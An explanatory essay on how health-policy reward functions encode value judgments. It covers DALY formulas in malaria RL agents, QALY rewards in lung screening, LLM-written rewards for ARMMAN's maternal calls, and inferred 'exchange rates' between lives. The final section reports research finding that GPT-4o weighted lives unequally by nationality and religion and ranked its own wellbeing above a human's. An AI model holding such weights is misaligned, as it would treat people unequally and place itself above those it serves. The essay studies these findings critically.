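### How much a death counts at each age

For each death from malaria, the printed reward function works out the years of life lost in two steps:

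```
x   = 46.6 − age at death   (or 0 if the person was older than 46.6)
YLL = x × 0.97^x
```

The 46.6 is a life expectancy from a set of African life tables. Murray's team had used one long life expectancy for the whole world so that a death in a poor country would not count for less. That reason matters little here, since the agents never compared Rachuonyo South with anywhere richer. But the formula uses 46.6 as a cut-off age, so it counts no years of life lost when a woman of 47 or a man of 70 dies of malaria. An agent that prevents such a death is rewarded only for a little less illness and a smaller hospital bill.

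Two of the studies that Bent and colleagues cite used the same figure differently. *Modeling the Cost Effectiveness of Malaria Control Interventions* (Stuckey, Stevenson and colleagues, 2014), an earlier simulation of nets and spraying in Rachuonyo South, explains that 46.6 is the life expectancy at birth in a table for Butajira, Ethiopia. It counted the years lost to each death as the remaining life expectancy at that age. People who have survived childhood can expect to live well beyond 46.6, so a death at 50 still counts as years of life lost. *Simulation of the cost-effectiveness of malaria vaccines* (Tediosi, Maire and colleagues, 2009) did the same. It used the Butajira table because the table describes an East African population with little malaria, which suggests how long people would live without the disease.

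The second line of the formula is stranger. Ordinary discounting reduces each lost year according to how far away it is. At this rate, a newborn's first lost year counts almost in full and the 46th for about a quarter. The printed formula instead multiplies all the lost years by the factor that belongs to the last one. The table compares the two methods, with the cut-off at 46.6 in both:

| Age at death | Years lost | Printed formula | Ordinary discounting |
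|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 11.3 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 11.7 | 23.6 |
| 14 | 32.6 | 12.1 | 20.7 |
| 30 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 40 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary discounting, a newborn's death counts almost twice as much as a death at 30. With the printed formula, it counts only 13% more, the same as a death at about 24 and less than a death at 14. The total peaks at about 33 lost years, and each year lost beyond that makes the death count for less.

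The first DALYs also gave extra weight to years in early adulthood, but Murray defended that choice in print, whereas nobody seems to have chosen this pattern. Bent and colleagues write that they use the 0.97 to discount future years of life lost, which is the ordinary method, so the equation could be a misprint and the code may do something else. Neither earlier study is a precedent for the pattern. Tediosi and colleagues discounted at 3% a year, and Stuckey and colleagues did not discount at all, partly because the Global Burden of Disease study had stopped doing so.

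The published totals are weak evidence about whether the code follows the printed formula. In the study by Stuckey and colleagues, nets for 56% of people and no spraying prevented about 1,410 deaths and 70,860 DALYs over five years. The genetic algorithm's closest policy, 55% nets and no spraying, averted only 8,690 DALYs. At 12.1 years per death, the most the printed formula allows, 1,410 deaths would come to about 17,000 DALYs. With ordinary discounting, they would come to more than 30,000 if most of the dead were small children. The genetic algorithm's figure is closer to the printed formula's total but only about half as large, so the two studies must also differ in some other way.

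The odd age pattern probably didn't change the agents' choices much. They could set only the overall coverage, and nets for 55% of the district protect a similar mix of ages whichever agent picks that number. The pattern would matter far more if an agent could choose whom to protect. Bent and colleagues mention households with young children as a group that later versions might target. Suppose an agent could prevent either ten deaths of newborns or ten deaths of 14-year-olds at the same cost, by giving nets to different households. Using the printed formula, it would choose the teenagers (121 DALYs averted, against 113 for the newborns), but with ordinary discounting it would choose the newborns (249 against 207).

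### The lowest ratio and the most health

Fixing the formula for years of life lost would not change the choice to minimize a ratio. The genetic algorithm's three best policies show the effect of that choice. The last column is an alternative score, explained below.

| Nets | Spraying | Cost per DALY averted | DALYs averted | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | $25.5 | 8,690 | 7,750 |
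| 55% | 21% | $26.8 | 11,600 | 10,280 |
| 76% | 0% | $28.3 | 11,700 | 10,290 |

The agent ranks the policy without spraying first, at $25.5 per DALY averted. Adding 21% spraying averts another 2,910 DALYs and raises the total net cost (cost per DALY multiplied by DALYs averted) from about $222,000 to about $311,000, so each extra DALY costs about $31 to avert. That is very cheap, but it raises the average, so the policy with spraying ranks second. An agent that minimizes a ratio stops as soon as averting the next DALY costs more than the average so far, even if almost anyone would think it worth the money.

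Choosing the policy with the lowest cost per DALY averted makes sense for a charity that could run the same programme in many similar districts, because it would get the most health for its money. With $311,000, the charity could pay for that policy in 1.4 districts and avert about 12,200 DALYs, more than the 11,600 it would avert by adding spraying in one district. But an official responsible only for Rachuonyo South would leave $89,000 unspent by choosing this policy, which is a good decision only if someone else uses that money to improve health at a similar cost per DALY.

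*Effects of pyrethroid resistance on the cost effectiveness of a mass distribution* (Briët, Penny and colleagues, 2013) used a different objective with the same simulator. Bent and colleagues cite it for how to convert the simulator's output into DALYs, but did not adopt its score. That score is net health benefit, which NICE also asks for, measured here in DALYs averted with a threshold of $235.28 per DALY. Applying it to the genetic algorithm's results reverses the ranking. The policy with the lowest ratio comes last, and the other two almost tie. The threshold is also a value judgment, but it is explicit, so a reader who disagrees can substitute another number. Anyone willing to pay more than about $31 per DALY would prefer nets plus spraying to nets alone.

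A cost-per-DALY ratio is also unreliable when a programme has very little effect. Stuckey and colleagues simulated a small programme of testing and treating schoolchildren, and in some runs the district did worse than with no programme, just by chance. If a $10,000 programme appears to avert −100 DALYs, its cost per DALY is −$100. An agent minimizing cost per DALY would prefer it to every programme that works. Bent and colleagues don't describe a rule for such cases.

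Chance may well have affected the genetic algorithm's ranking too. Briët and colleagues found that episodes of malaria without death or lasting damage made up more than 99% of all episodes but at most 5.4% of DALYs. The score therefore depends mostly on deaths, which are few and vary widely between runs. In the neural-network agent's results, 55% nets with 8% spraying averted 11,600 DALYs, while the same nets with 28% spraying averted 11,000, even though more spraying shouldn't make people sicker. Stuckey and colleagues, who averaged many runs over 14 versions of the model, found that adding 70% spraying to 56% nets averted only about 620 more DALYs.

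Nets and spraying together cost only $19,000 more in the second policy than in the first. The other $70,000 of the difference in cost would have to come from smaller savings on hospital care, which is odd for a policy that averted more DALYs. That $70,000 could be noise, or a result of the smoothing that the researchers used to find the best policies. If only the $19,000 is real, each extra DALY averted cost less than $7.

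The published costs also seem to include only one round of spraying. With 58% net coverage and 33% spraying coverage in a population of 100,000, the nets cost about $494,000 and one round of spraying about $24,000, which is close to the published total of $519,000. But the spraying price of $0.73 per person covers a single annual campaign, and the plan was to spray every year. Including five rounds would raise the cost per extra DALY averted from $31 to about $52. The price of spraying also varies. *Cost and cost-effectiveness of indoor residual spraying with pirimiphos-methyl*, which evaluated a different insecticide in Mozambique, reports $8.26 per person protected.

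So the table is poor evidence about whether Rachuonyo South should spray a fifth of its houses. It does show that the top-ranked policy depends on the objective, even when the estimates are the same.

### What the researchers concluded

The district's actual coverage was 56% for nets and 70% for spraying. Bent and colleagues report that all three agents made the same three recommendations: keep the nets and stop spraying, keep the nets and spray less, or add nets and stop spraying. The researchers thought this challenged the common advice to maximize net coverage first. They suggested that once enough people have nets, spraying 20% to 30% of households might be better value than handing out more nets.

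The researchers added that any extra money should go to more nets, to improve health further. They therefore distinguished between value for money and total health, although the reward included only value for money. They also called the work preliminary, noting that it covered one place and didn't allow for targeting.

An official who saw only the winning score of $25.5 would not know that the policy averts a quarter fewer DALYs than the runner-up, or that deaths after age 46 hardly count. The score also excludes any harm after the fifth year, when the simulation ends. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control*, give the example of heavy spraying that breeds resistant mosquitoes and lets malaria spread again years later.

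The agents' plan had a lower total net cost than the district's existing policy, at about $222,000 against $307,000. It cost more per DALY, at $25.5 against $4.29, because Stuckey and colleagues counted about eight times as many DALYs in their estimate for the existing policy. The official might also mistakenly conclude from the per-DALY figures that the agents' plan was six times worse.

Their study is easier to question because it gives two ratios for each expansion of the programme. Raising coverage to 80% for nets and 90% for spraying would cost an average of $7.39 per DALY averted, but $53.75 for each additional DALY averted compared with the existing policy. They judged the existing policy to be the most cost-effective, and the largest expansion, which added school testing, to have the greatest effect on health. They also judged every combination affordable by the standards of Kenyan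 health spending. A health minister can disagree with any of these judgments because the study reports the figures behind them.

### A competition task

Bent and his colleagues soon made the simulator usable by others. They showed it at a machine-learning conference in 2018 (Bent, Remy and Bore, 2018, *A machine learning environment to determine novel malaria policies*). Remy and Bent report that three competitions used the platform in 2019 (2020, *A Global Health Gym Environment for RL Applications*).

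In the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, entrants wrote algorithms that chose malaria-control coverage separately for each of five years. Each algorithm had only 20 attempts to learn a good plan. *Policy Learning for Malaria Control* (Nguyen, Karim and colleagues, 2019), which describes the seventh-place entry, calls the rewards "float numbers", meaning decimal numbers. The simulator returned a reward after each year and added up the five. Random choices earned about 160 points. With the better of two search methods in each case, the team averaged about 400 in one practice environment and 500 in the other. They knew that the task was about cost-effectiveness but didn't need to know what a point stood for, and their paper doesn't explain it. Zou and colleagues, who also entered, say that the reward comes from an economic analysis and refer readers to Bent and colleagues for details.

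Another competition took place at the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers, in Nairobi that August. The official page, Zindi's *IBM Malaria Challenge* (2019), said that IBM would score entries "using a single evaluation algorithm". It didn't mention DALYs, life expectancy or discounting. Participants got code for running the simulated environment but no data.

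Makondo, Folarin and colleagues (2021), at IBM and two African academic institutes, later used the same environment to compare algorithms. Their paper, *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control*, found that simple methods were good enough and often beat more advanced ones. In passing, they suggest yet another objective, under which the best policy could be the one that meets a set target at the lowest cost. With a target of 10,000 DALYs averted, this would rule out the genetic algorithm's best policy and select the one with 21% spraying.

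This division of labour was deliberate. In the slides *Accelerating model driven discovery with ML*, Remy (2023) lists model developers, algorithm developers and policymakers as separate groups, and states that the environment defines "Action goodness". This is a sensible way to build software, because someone good at search algorithms can contribute without learning health economics. But it also means that dozens of people can compete to maximize a formula that none of them has a reason to check. Policymakers are even further removed from the formula. In an article for TriplePundit (2018), one of the researchers presented the work as a way to help officials make decisions, and those officials would be relying on an age cut-off that the contestants didn't need to know about.

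### Lung screening with a QALY reward

Designers of cancer-screening models often use QALYs as the objective. The model in *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems* (Li, Toumazis and Xiang, 2026), for example, decides each year from age 50 to 100 whether a current or former smoker should have a lung scan. Nobody can observe directly whether the person has an early cancer, so the model estimates the probability and updates it after each scan or symptom. It then works backwards from age 100 to find the policy with the highest expected total QALYs.

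To give every possible life a score, the researchers needed:

- a weight for each year lived, which depends on age, sex, stage of cancer and whether the person smokes;
- a loss for having a scan, and a further loss for a false alarm and the tests that follow;
- a lump sum at diagnosis for all the QALYs the patient can still expect, which depends on age and the stage of the cancer;
- a final value for people still alive at 100;
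- a discount rate, which they set at 3% a year.

The model stops following patients once they have a diagnosis, so the designers have to set a lump sum in advance to represent everything that happens afterwards, including treatment, recovery or death. The discount rate matters because a scan's benefits come later than its costs.

The weights for smoking raise Harris's objection to the QALY again. If a year as a heavy smoker has a lower weight than a year as a former smoker, the model gets a smaller reward for extending a heavy smoker's life, while the penalty for a false alarm may be the same. The model does meet Brock's condition for using such weights, since it makes decisions for one patient at a time, and the patient who experiences the false alarms is also the one who may benefit. But that patient may dread a false alarm much more or much less than the average used in the reward.

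Li and colleagues wanted a screening policy that would still work if the assumed rates at which cancer develops were wrong. They planned for the worst case within a range of possible rates, then compared the resulting policy with an existing one in 300 altered versions of the disease model at each of seven levels of error. For men who smoked heavily, with a moderate level of error, their best policy gained 0.049 QALYs per person, or about 18 days of full health. Per 100,000 men, it led to 12 fewer deaths from lung cancer and 5,667 more false alarms, or about 470 extra false alarms for each death prevented.

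A gain of 0.049 QALYs per man comes to 4,900 QALYs per 100,000 men. Twelve prevented deaths can't explain that, because each would have to be worth more than 400 QALYs, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere in the reward. Much of it may come from the values assigned at diagnosis, since the new policy finds more cancers at an early stage and an early diagnosis presumably brings a larger lump sum.

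The tests can't show whether that is so, because Li and colleagues varied the disease but kept the whole reward fixed. The tests can show how the policy performs if cancer spreads faster than expected, but not whether it would still recommend the extra scans if a false alarm counted for twice as much.

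## Reward functions written by language models for a maternal health programme

The designers of the malaria and lung-screening models wrote their reward functions themselves. Researchers at Harvard, Google and elsewhere have tried using a language model instead, so that a health official can type a priority in ordinary English and get a reward function back. They tested this on data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers.

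### Choosing which mothers to call

Women who join ARMMAN's mMitra service get weekly automated calls with health advice until their child's first birthday. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 90% of these women live below the international poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but can reach only a small fraction each week. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI selected which women they should call. It served more than 350,000 mothers, and the project ended in summer 2025.

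SAHELI treats the choice as a restless bandit problem. It is called "restless" because each woman's situation can change from week to week even if nobody calls her, whereas the malaria agents' slot machines stayed the same until an agent played one. A woman counts as engaged in a week if she listens to more than 30 seconds of at least one message. SAHELI estimates her chance of being engaged next week with a call and without one.

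It then gives her a priority score, the Whittle index. If the planner received a bonus for every week it did not call her, her index would be the smallest bonus that made calling and not calling equally good. A woman who will listen anyway has an index of about 0. If a call would raise another woman's chance of listening from 0.2 to 0.6, and only next week mattered, her index would be 0.4. Health workers call the women with the highest scores.

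The reward is one point for each woman who is engaged in a given week and nothing for the others. By that standard, the system worked in a seven-week pilot with 23,003 women, reducing the decline in engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by only 5%, which could easily have been due to chance.

### Engagement as a stand-in for health

Engagement is a target variable, like five-year survival in the liver score, but ARMMAN cares about the health of mothers and babies. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between the two in a randomized trial of 34,453 women. Among those surveyed, the women health workers had called did 28% better on a question about taking calcium pills after delivery. They also did 22% better on a question about iron pills, though that result was not statistically significant by the usual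 standard (p = 0.098).

This is encouraging but not very strong evidence. The survey had 23 questions, so we would expect about one to reach significance by chance. The researchers also included women in the treated group only if they had answered the health worker's call, but applied no such filter to the control group. Women who pick up the phone may be more likely to take their pills. The researchers matched the groups on the Whittle index, which may not remove that difference.

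Even if listening does improve health, it probably doesn't help every woman equally. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports feedback from ARMMAN staff that the system gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. The staff thought listening mattered much less for lower-risk mothers because they have other sources of help, but the reward counted it the same for all mothers.

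Changing the reward by hand to favour high-risk women can still leave most of them without calls. Jain and colleagues gave low-risk women a constant reward whether or not they listened, so that calling them gained nothing, and kept the full point for high-risk women who listened. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women then had no chance of getting a call. The planner was still maximizing total listening, so it presumably gave its calls to the high-risk women who responded best.

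The paper's own method starts from an instruction such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk women". A program edits past call lists to follow the instruction, then searches for rewards that would have produced the edited lists. With those rewards, only 7 high-risk women had no chance of a call. A manager would see a simulation of the effects before approving the change.

### A priority typed in English

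Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, gave the job of writing the reward to Gemini Pro, a Google language model. Their system works in a loop:

1. A planner types a command, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution."
2. The language model gets the command and a numbered list of facts about each woman, including her age band, income, schooling, language and whose phone she uses. It writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
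3. A program trains a calling policy on each candidate and simulates the results, using listening patterns estimated from ARMMAN's records.
4. For each candidate, the program reports what share of all the engaged weeks came from each group of women.
5. The model picks the candidate whose shares fit the command best, and sees it as an example when it writes the next pair.

The researchers tested 16 commands. Some named a simple group, such as Hindi speakers or women who don't own a phone. Others combined facts, such as wanting calls before 10:30 a.m. and having registered through an NGO. For each command, they wrote what they considered the true reward function, which the model never saw. They scored a policy 0 if it did no better under that function than calling women at random, and 1 if it did as well as a policy trained on it. The existing reward averaged 0.57, the model's first attempts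 0.85, and the full loop 0.92.

These scores show that the model can usually find the right group, but they depend on the researchers' answers being right. For the command about the oldest women, the "true" function was:

```
reward = 0.1 × engaged + 2 × engaged × (aged 51 to 60)
```

An engaged week is worth 2.1 points for a woman in the oldest band and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. If only next week mattered, raising an older woman's chance of listening by 3 percentage points would score higher than raising a younger woman's by 60. That's hard to describe as a slight focus. One of the model's answers gave older women 1.2 points and everyone else 1, which seems closer to what the planner typed. The prompt contained a sample answer with the weights 0.1 and 2, so a model could match the researchers' ratio by copying it.

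### One instruction, different winners

The vaguest command asked the model to infer "technical challenges in reaching the phone" and give slight preference to the women affected. The researchers took this to mean women who use a husband's or relative's phone. In one run that they print in full, the model chose a formula that mostly rewards youth, with extra points for speaking Gujarati or using a family phone. An engaged week then earns:

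| Woman | Researchers' formula | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, has her own phone | 0.1 | 5 |
| Aged 35, uses her husband's phone | 2.1 | 1 |
| Aged 35, uses a family phone | 2.1 | 3 |

The first woman has the lowest priority under one formula and the highest under the other. The model had little chance of detecting this from the simulation, because women with their own phones accounted for 33.8% of engaged weeks under this formula and 34.7% under the rival candidate, which did take account of phone ownership. The system still averaged 0.92 on this command, although very few of the facts it used matched the researchers' choices. Behari and colleagues suggest that it may find substitutes that correlate with the right ones.

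Shares can also mislead. If older women's engaged weeks fall from 100 out of 400 to 90 out of 300, their share rises from 25% to 30% even though they listen less. A model that had to favour older women would rank the second result higher.

A command can have several meanings even when the groups in it are clear. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, give two ways to code a request to prioritize two groups. For low-income women and older women, they would be:

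```
both:    engaged × low income × older
either:  engaged × low income + engaged × older
```

The planner's "and" is compatible with either formula, but the choice of formula can change who gets a call. Suppose a call would add two weeks of listening for a woman who is poor and older, or five weeks for a woman who is poor and young. The first formula scores these calls 2 and 0, so the older woman gets the call. The second scores them 4 and 5, so the younger woman gets it.

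### Letting the planner choose the rule

When a command names two groups, one formula may help the first group and another may help the second. Verma and colleagues found that the earlier system chose between such formulas unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a formula that was worse for both groups than another candidate it had written.

In the Social Choice Language Model, a language model writes 20 candidate reward functions for each command, but a separate component chooses among them. This component scores each candidate by how much it benefits each group compared with the existing reward. It then combines the scores using a social welfare function chosen by the user, which is a rule for turning several groups' welfare into one number. The user can choose the sum of the gains, their product, or the smallest gain.

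Suppose one candidate raises engagement by 9% for older women and 1% for low-income women, and another raises it by 4% for each:

| Rule | Gains of (9, 1) | Gains of (4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | (9, 1) |
| Product | 9 | 16 | (4, 4) |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |

The sum ignores how the gains are divided, the minimum looks only at the group that gains least, and the product is in between. If the first candidate's gains were 9 and 2, its product would be 18 and it would win under that rule too, but it would still lose under the minimum. All three rules belong to one family:

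```
welfare = ( (gain₁^p + gain₂^p) / 2 )^(1/p)
```

With p = 1, this formula ranks candidates as the sum does. As p approaches 0, it ranks them as the product does, and as p approaches minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. A lower p gives more weight to the group that gains less. At p = 0.5, gains of (9, 1) and (4, 4) both score 4, so anyone who prefers the even division is in effect choosing a p below 0.5.

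The ranking also depends on the units. Suppose the older women had 100 engaged weeks between them under the existing reward and the low-income women had 1,000. In weeks, the first candidate's gains are 9 and 10, and the second's are 4 and 40. The sum is now higher for the second candidate (44 against 19) and the minimum is higher for the first (9 against 4), so both rankings reverse. Only the ranking by product stays the same. Verma and colleagues measure gains relative to the existing reward, which treats a 1% gain for a small group as equal to a 1% gain for a large one. That may be sensible, but the planner can't change it by choosing a different rule from the menu.

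### How the rules compared with the language model

Verma and colleagues tested the system on 12 commands that each named two groups, such as the young and the poor. Each simulation had 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The table shows the average percentage change in engagement relative to the existing reward. It counts as "low" or "high" either the most extreme band of income, age or education, or the three most extreme bands:

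| Who picks the formula | Sum, one band | Worse-off group, one band | Sum, three bands | Worse-off group, three bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.2 | −5.3 | −8.7 | −7.7 |
| Sum rule | 21.5 | 2.2 | −3.4 | −4.4 |
| Product rule | 20.6 | 2.1 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| Minimum rule | 11.5 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

When the language model chose alone, one of the two groups that the planner had asked to help usually ended up worse off than before. All three rules did better. (These figures use scores from simulation. When a language model scored the candidates instead, the results were worse, and the product rule did worse than the language model alone.)

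A planner might choose the minimum rule to protect whichever group gains less. When "low income" meant only the poorest band, that group did no better under the minimum rule than under the sum rule, and the total gain was about half as large. When it meant the poorest three bands, the minimum rule protected the worse-off group better, but both columns were negative under every method. The definition of "low income" therefore made more difference than the choice of rule, since it determined whether the programme seemed to help the poor at all.

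The product rule behaved almost exactly like the sum. This may be because it only works with positive scores, while a group's engagement can also fall. One alternative is to divide each group's new level by its old level and multiply the two ratios. But a candidate that raised engagement by 9% in one group and 1% in the other would then score about 1.10 (1.09 × 1.01), while one that raised both by 4% would score about 1.08 (1.04 × 1.04), so this version would pick the lopsided candidate.

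The separate component is more clearly useful for limiting side effects. A command to favour low-income women also reduced listening among highly educated women, which a planner might not expect. Verma and colleagues let the planner add a condition that engagement should shift as little as possible between groups the command doesn't mention. With the sum rule, this condition cut the unintended shift by about two thirds, and the intended groups still gained. Adding the same condition to the language model's prompt instead barely reduced the shift and eliminated the intended groups' gain.

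All these numbers depend on simulated responses to calls. ARMMAN had made too few calls for a reliable estimate of how much a call helped each woman, so the researchers generated those effects from age, income and education. They took women's behaviour without a call from real records.

### Training a small model on preferences

Repeated simulation is slow, and a nonprofit may not want to send sensitive data to a large company's model. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) therefore trained Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, to write good reward functions on the first attempt. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

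The preferences came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, not from mothers or health workers. For each of 190 commands, the researchers had the model propose 20 reward functions, simulated the results, and asked it to judge 50 pairs, ten times each. This produced 9,500 comparisons.

Their version of DPO makes the small model less confident where the judge was inconsistent. If the judge picks a function five times out of ten, one of the settings they tried treats the true rate as anywhere from 34% to 66% and trains the model on the worst case in that range. If the judge picks it nine times, the range narrows to 81% to 99%. This protects against inconsistent judgments but not against a questionable choice the judge makes every time.

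The best version scored 5,797 on the reward functions written by Behari's team, compared with 5,465 for ordinary DPO and 6,073 for the Decision-Language Model with a newer Gemini. Both trained models improved when the researchers deliberately flipped preferences 30% of the time. Kim and colleagues think the flips may have stopped the models from fitting spurious patterns, and say the labels were already very noisy. Since flipping some of the judge's preferences helped, those preferences probably weren't a good guide to what health workers want.

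One command asked for a formula that favoured both young and elderly beneficiaries. Ordinary DPO produced one that gave extra points for little schooling and low income, which the command hadn't mentioned. A poor woman of 35 with little schooling scored 4, the same as a better-off, educated woman of 25. The new method dropped the points for income but kept those for schooling. Kim and colleagues describe the new method's answers as more cautious.

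ARMMAN does not appear to have used any of these reward-writing systems to decide whom to call. The Decision-Language Model and the Social Choice Language Model were not deployed, according to their papers, and Kim and colleagues also worked in simulation. The five-year account by Verma and colleagues describes SAHELI with its original reward of one point per engaged woman. Some simulations are also much easier than the real problem. In *VORTEX* (2025), which tests another way for a language model to adjust rewards, the planner can call 400 of 800 mothers every week. In the data that Jain and colleagues used, ARMMAN made 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible women. When the planner can call half the mothers, favouring one group takes much less away from the others.

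### Judgments the rule leaves out

An explicit rule gives people something definite to argue about. A health worker who sees that the planner chose the sum, and that a candidate with more evenly spread gains was rejected, can object to that choice. If the language model chooses alone, the health worker has only a formula and perhaps an explanation that the model wrote afterwards.

But the rule can only compare gains in listening. If one group would learn from the messages to take iron pills and another already takes them, an extra engaged week counts the same for both. Using a sum, a product or a minimum would not correct this.

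The list of facts about each woman limits what a planner can ask for. Behari and colleagues left out pregnancy history to focus on broader social categories, so their system couldn't give priority to women who had miscarried, even if a doctor asked for it. ARMMAN doesn't collect caste or religion, which protects women's privacy, but it means nobody can check directly whether a new formula moves calls away from a particular caste. The data do include language, which Behari and colleagues describe as an important indicator of ethnicity in India, so a command to favour Hindi speakers may also favour some ethnic groups over others.

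The person typing the command also has interests. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists strategic feedback from people as a problem that researchers still need to study. For instance, a manager might word a request to favour women in one district, and the system would treat it like any other priority.

The language model can also mistranslate an English command into code. In a sample that Verma and colleagues print, the model is told to focus on young mothers and writes a formula that rewards feature 7. In the list it had received, the age bands are features 0 to 4, and feature 7 means that a woman's schooling ended between sixth and ninth grade. Feature 7 was the youngest age band in the earlier system's list, so the sample may be left over from that numbering. If ARMMAN ran such a formula, health workers would call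 women with that level of schooling while their manager believed they were calling young mothers. Rereading the command would not reveal the error, but the manager could catch it by comparing the simulated results for each age group with those under the old reward.

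## Exchange rates between lives inferred from language models

When a language model writes a reward function for ARMMAN, its judgment is written in code that a manager can read and test. If someone instead asks a model directly which of two groups to help, the model gives only an answer, so anyone who wants to know how it weighs the groups has to infer that from its choices.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to infer these exchange rates and tries it on 23 models. In its best-known result, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The paper estimates that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

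### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Each prompt describes two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, because a model's answers can vary. They also swapped the two options, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

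They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much the model favours each outcome, that would best reproduce these choices. In the statistical model they used, every outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ around it:

```
chance of choosing x over y = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability, which is 50% when there is no gap and approaches 100% as the gap grows. Suppose saving one life has an average utility of 1.0 in country J and 0.3 in country K, with a σ of 0.5 for both. The model should then choose the life in J about 84% of the time.

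To compare different numbers of lives, the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve for each country:

```
utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b
```

Since ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of saving one life, while a determines how fast utility rises with the number saved. For the two invented countries, the curves might be:

```
country J:   0.5 × ln(N) + 1.0
country K:   0.5 × ln(N) + 0.3
```

One life in J has a utility of 1.0. N lives in K have the same utility when 0.5 × ln(N) + 0.3 = 1.0, so ln(N) = 1.4 and N is about 4.1. The exchange rate is roughly four lives in K for one in J.

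This rate depends on a as well as on how the model ranks the two countries. If a were 0.25 for both, the same gap of 0.7 between single lives would give a rate of about 16 to 1. A rate of ten to one could therefore mean that nationality affects the model's choices a lot, or that the number of lives affects them very little. If a differs between the countries, the rate changes with the number of lives. If a were 0.7 for K only, one life in J would match 2.7 lives in K, but ten lives in J would match only 14. Mazeika and colleagues publish one rate for each pair, which combines the comparisons in both directions.

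Using a logarithmic utility curve is also an assumption about value. Under this curve, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 10 instead of 1, whereas a QALY total would count every extra person in full. Mazeika and colleagues chose the curve because it usually fitted the models' choices very well, and they excluded any goods it didn't fit well.

The same method revealed other unequal rates. GPT-4o traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The wellbeing comparisons used QALYs, but it is hard to say what a QALY would be for a language model, which has no mobility or self-care to rate on a questionnaire.

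### Weights that nobody chose

Murray's team gave reasons for the age weights in the first DALYs, and critics could attack those reasons. Even Schroeder's David could have named the textbook his 3% came from. But nobody appears to have decided that GPT-4o should value a Pakistani life above an American one. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that such preferences come largely from the models' training text. Companies train on much of the same text, and the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable.

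There is also no formula to inspect. The closest thing is a probe, a simple program that predicts a model's utilities from its internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes worked better on larger models, where they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This suggests that something inside the model tracks its preferences. But the researchers trained the probes on the same forced choices, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether those choices were a good measure of the preferences.

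The same approach can produce a discount rate that nobody set. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. Its choices fitted a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, unlike the constant yearly percentage in the Treasury's guidance. The test used money, and the model might treat future health differently.

When NHSBT found that its liver score treated hospital patients oddly, it set one factor to zero. A developer who dislikes GPT-4o's exchange rates has no such factor to change and would have to retrain the model. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, training it to match the votes of a citizens' assembly simulated by a larger language model. The simulated citizens had ages, jobs and incomes taken from US census records, but no real people voted. After training, the small model's agreement with the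 assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%.

### Adding a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two different scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, which forced the model to favour one country, a ranking of countries appeared much as before. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison.

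Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask the questions. The result is hard to reconcile with a strong preference, because someone who would really give up ten Americans to save one Japanese person shouldn't be neutral between American and Japanese lives.

But a model has probably also learned to answer "no preference". Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country's people if asked outright. A model could give that answer and still favour people from some countries when it makes decisions. The two scales show that the ranking depends on the format, but they don't show which format better predicts what GPT-4o would do if it had to choose between two patients.

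Indifference alone doesn't explain the forced choices either. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever order the options were in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, which counts such answers as ties, and the resulting utilities predicted the models' choices better. If GPT-4o had treated all nationalities alike, its answers should have produced ties between countries. Something consistently influenced its answers, though it could be as slight as the tone of its training text about each country.

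The wording of the question may have contributed. It refers to an "implied state of the world" and doesn't specify that the people in the other option will die, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news. News that ten people in Nigeria have survived a terminal illness might suggest that treatment there is improving, and a model could choose that option for this reason without placing a higher value on Nigerian lives.

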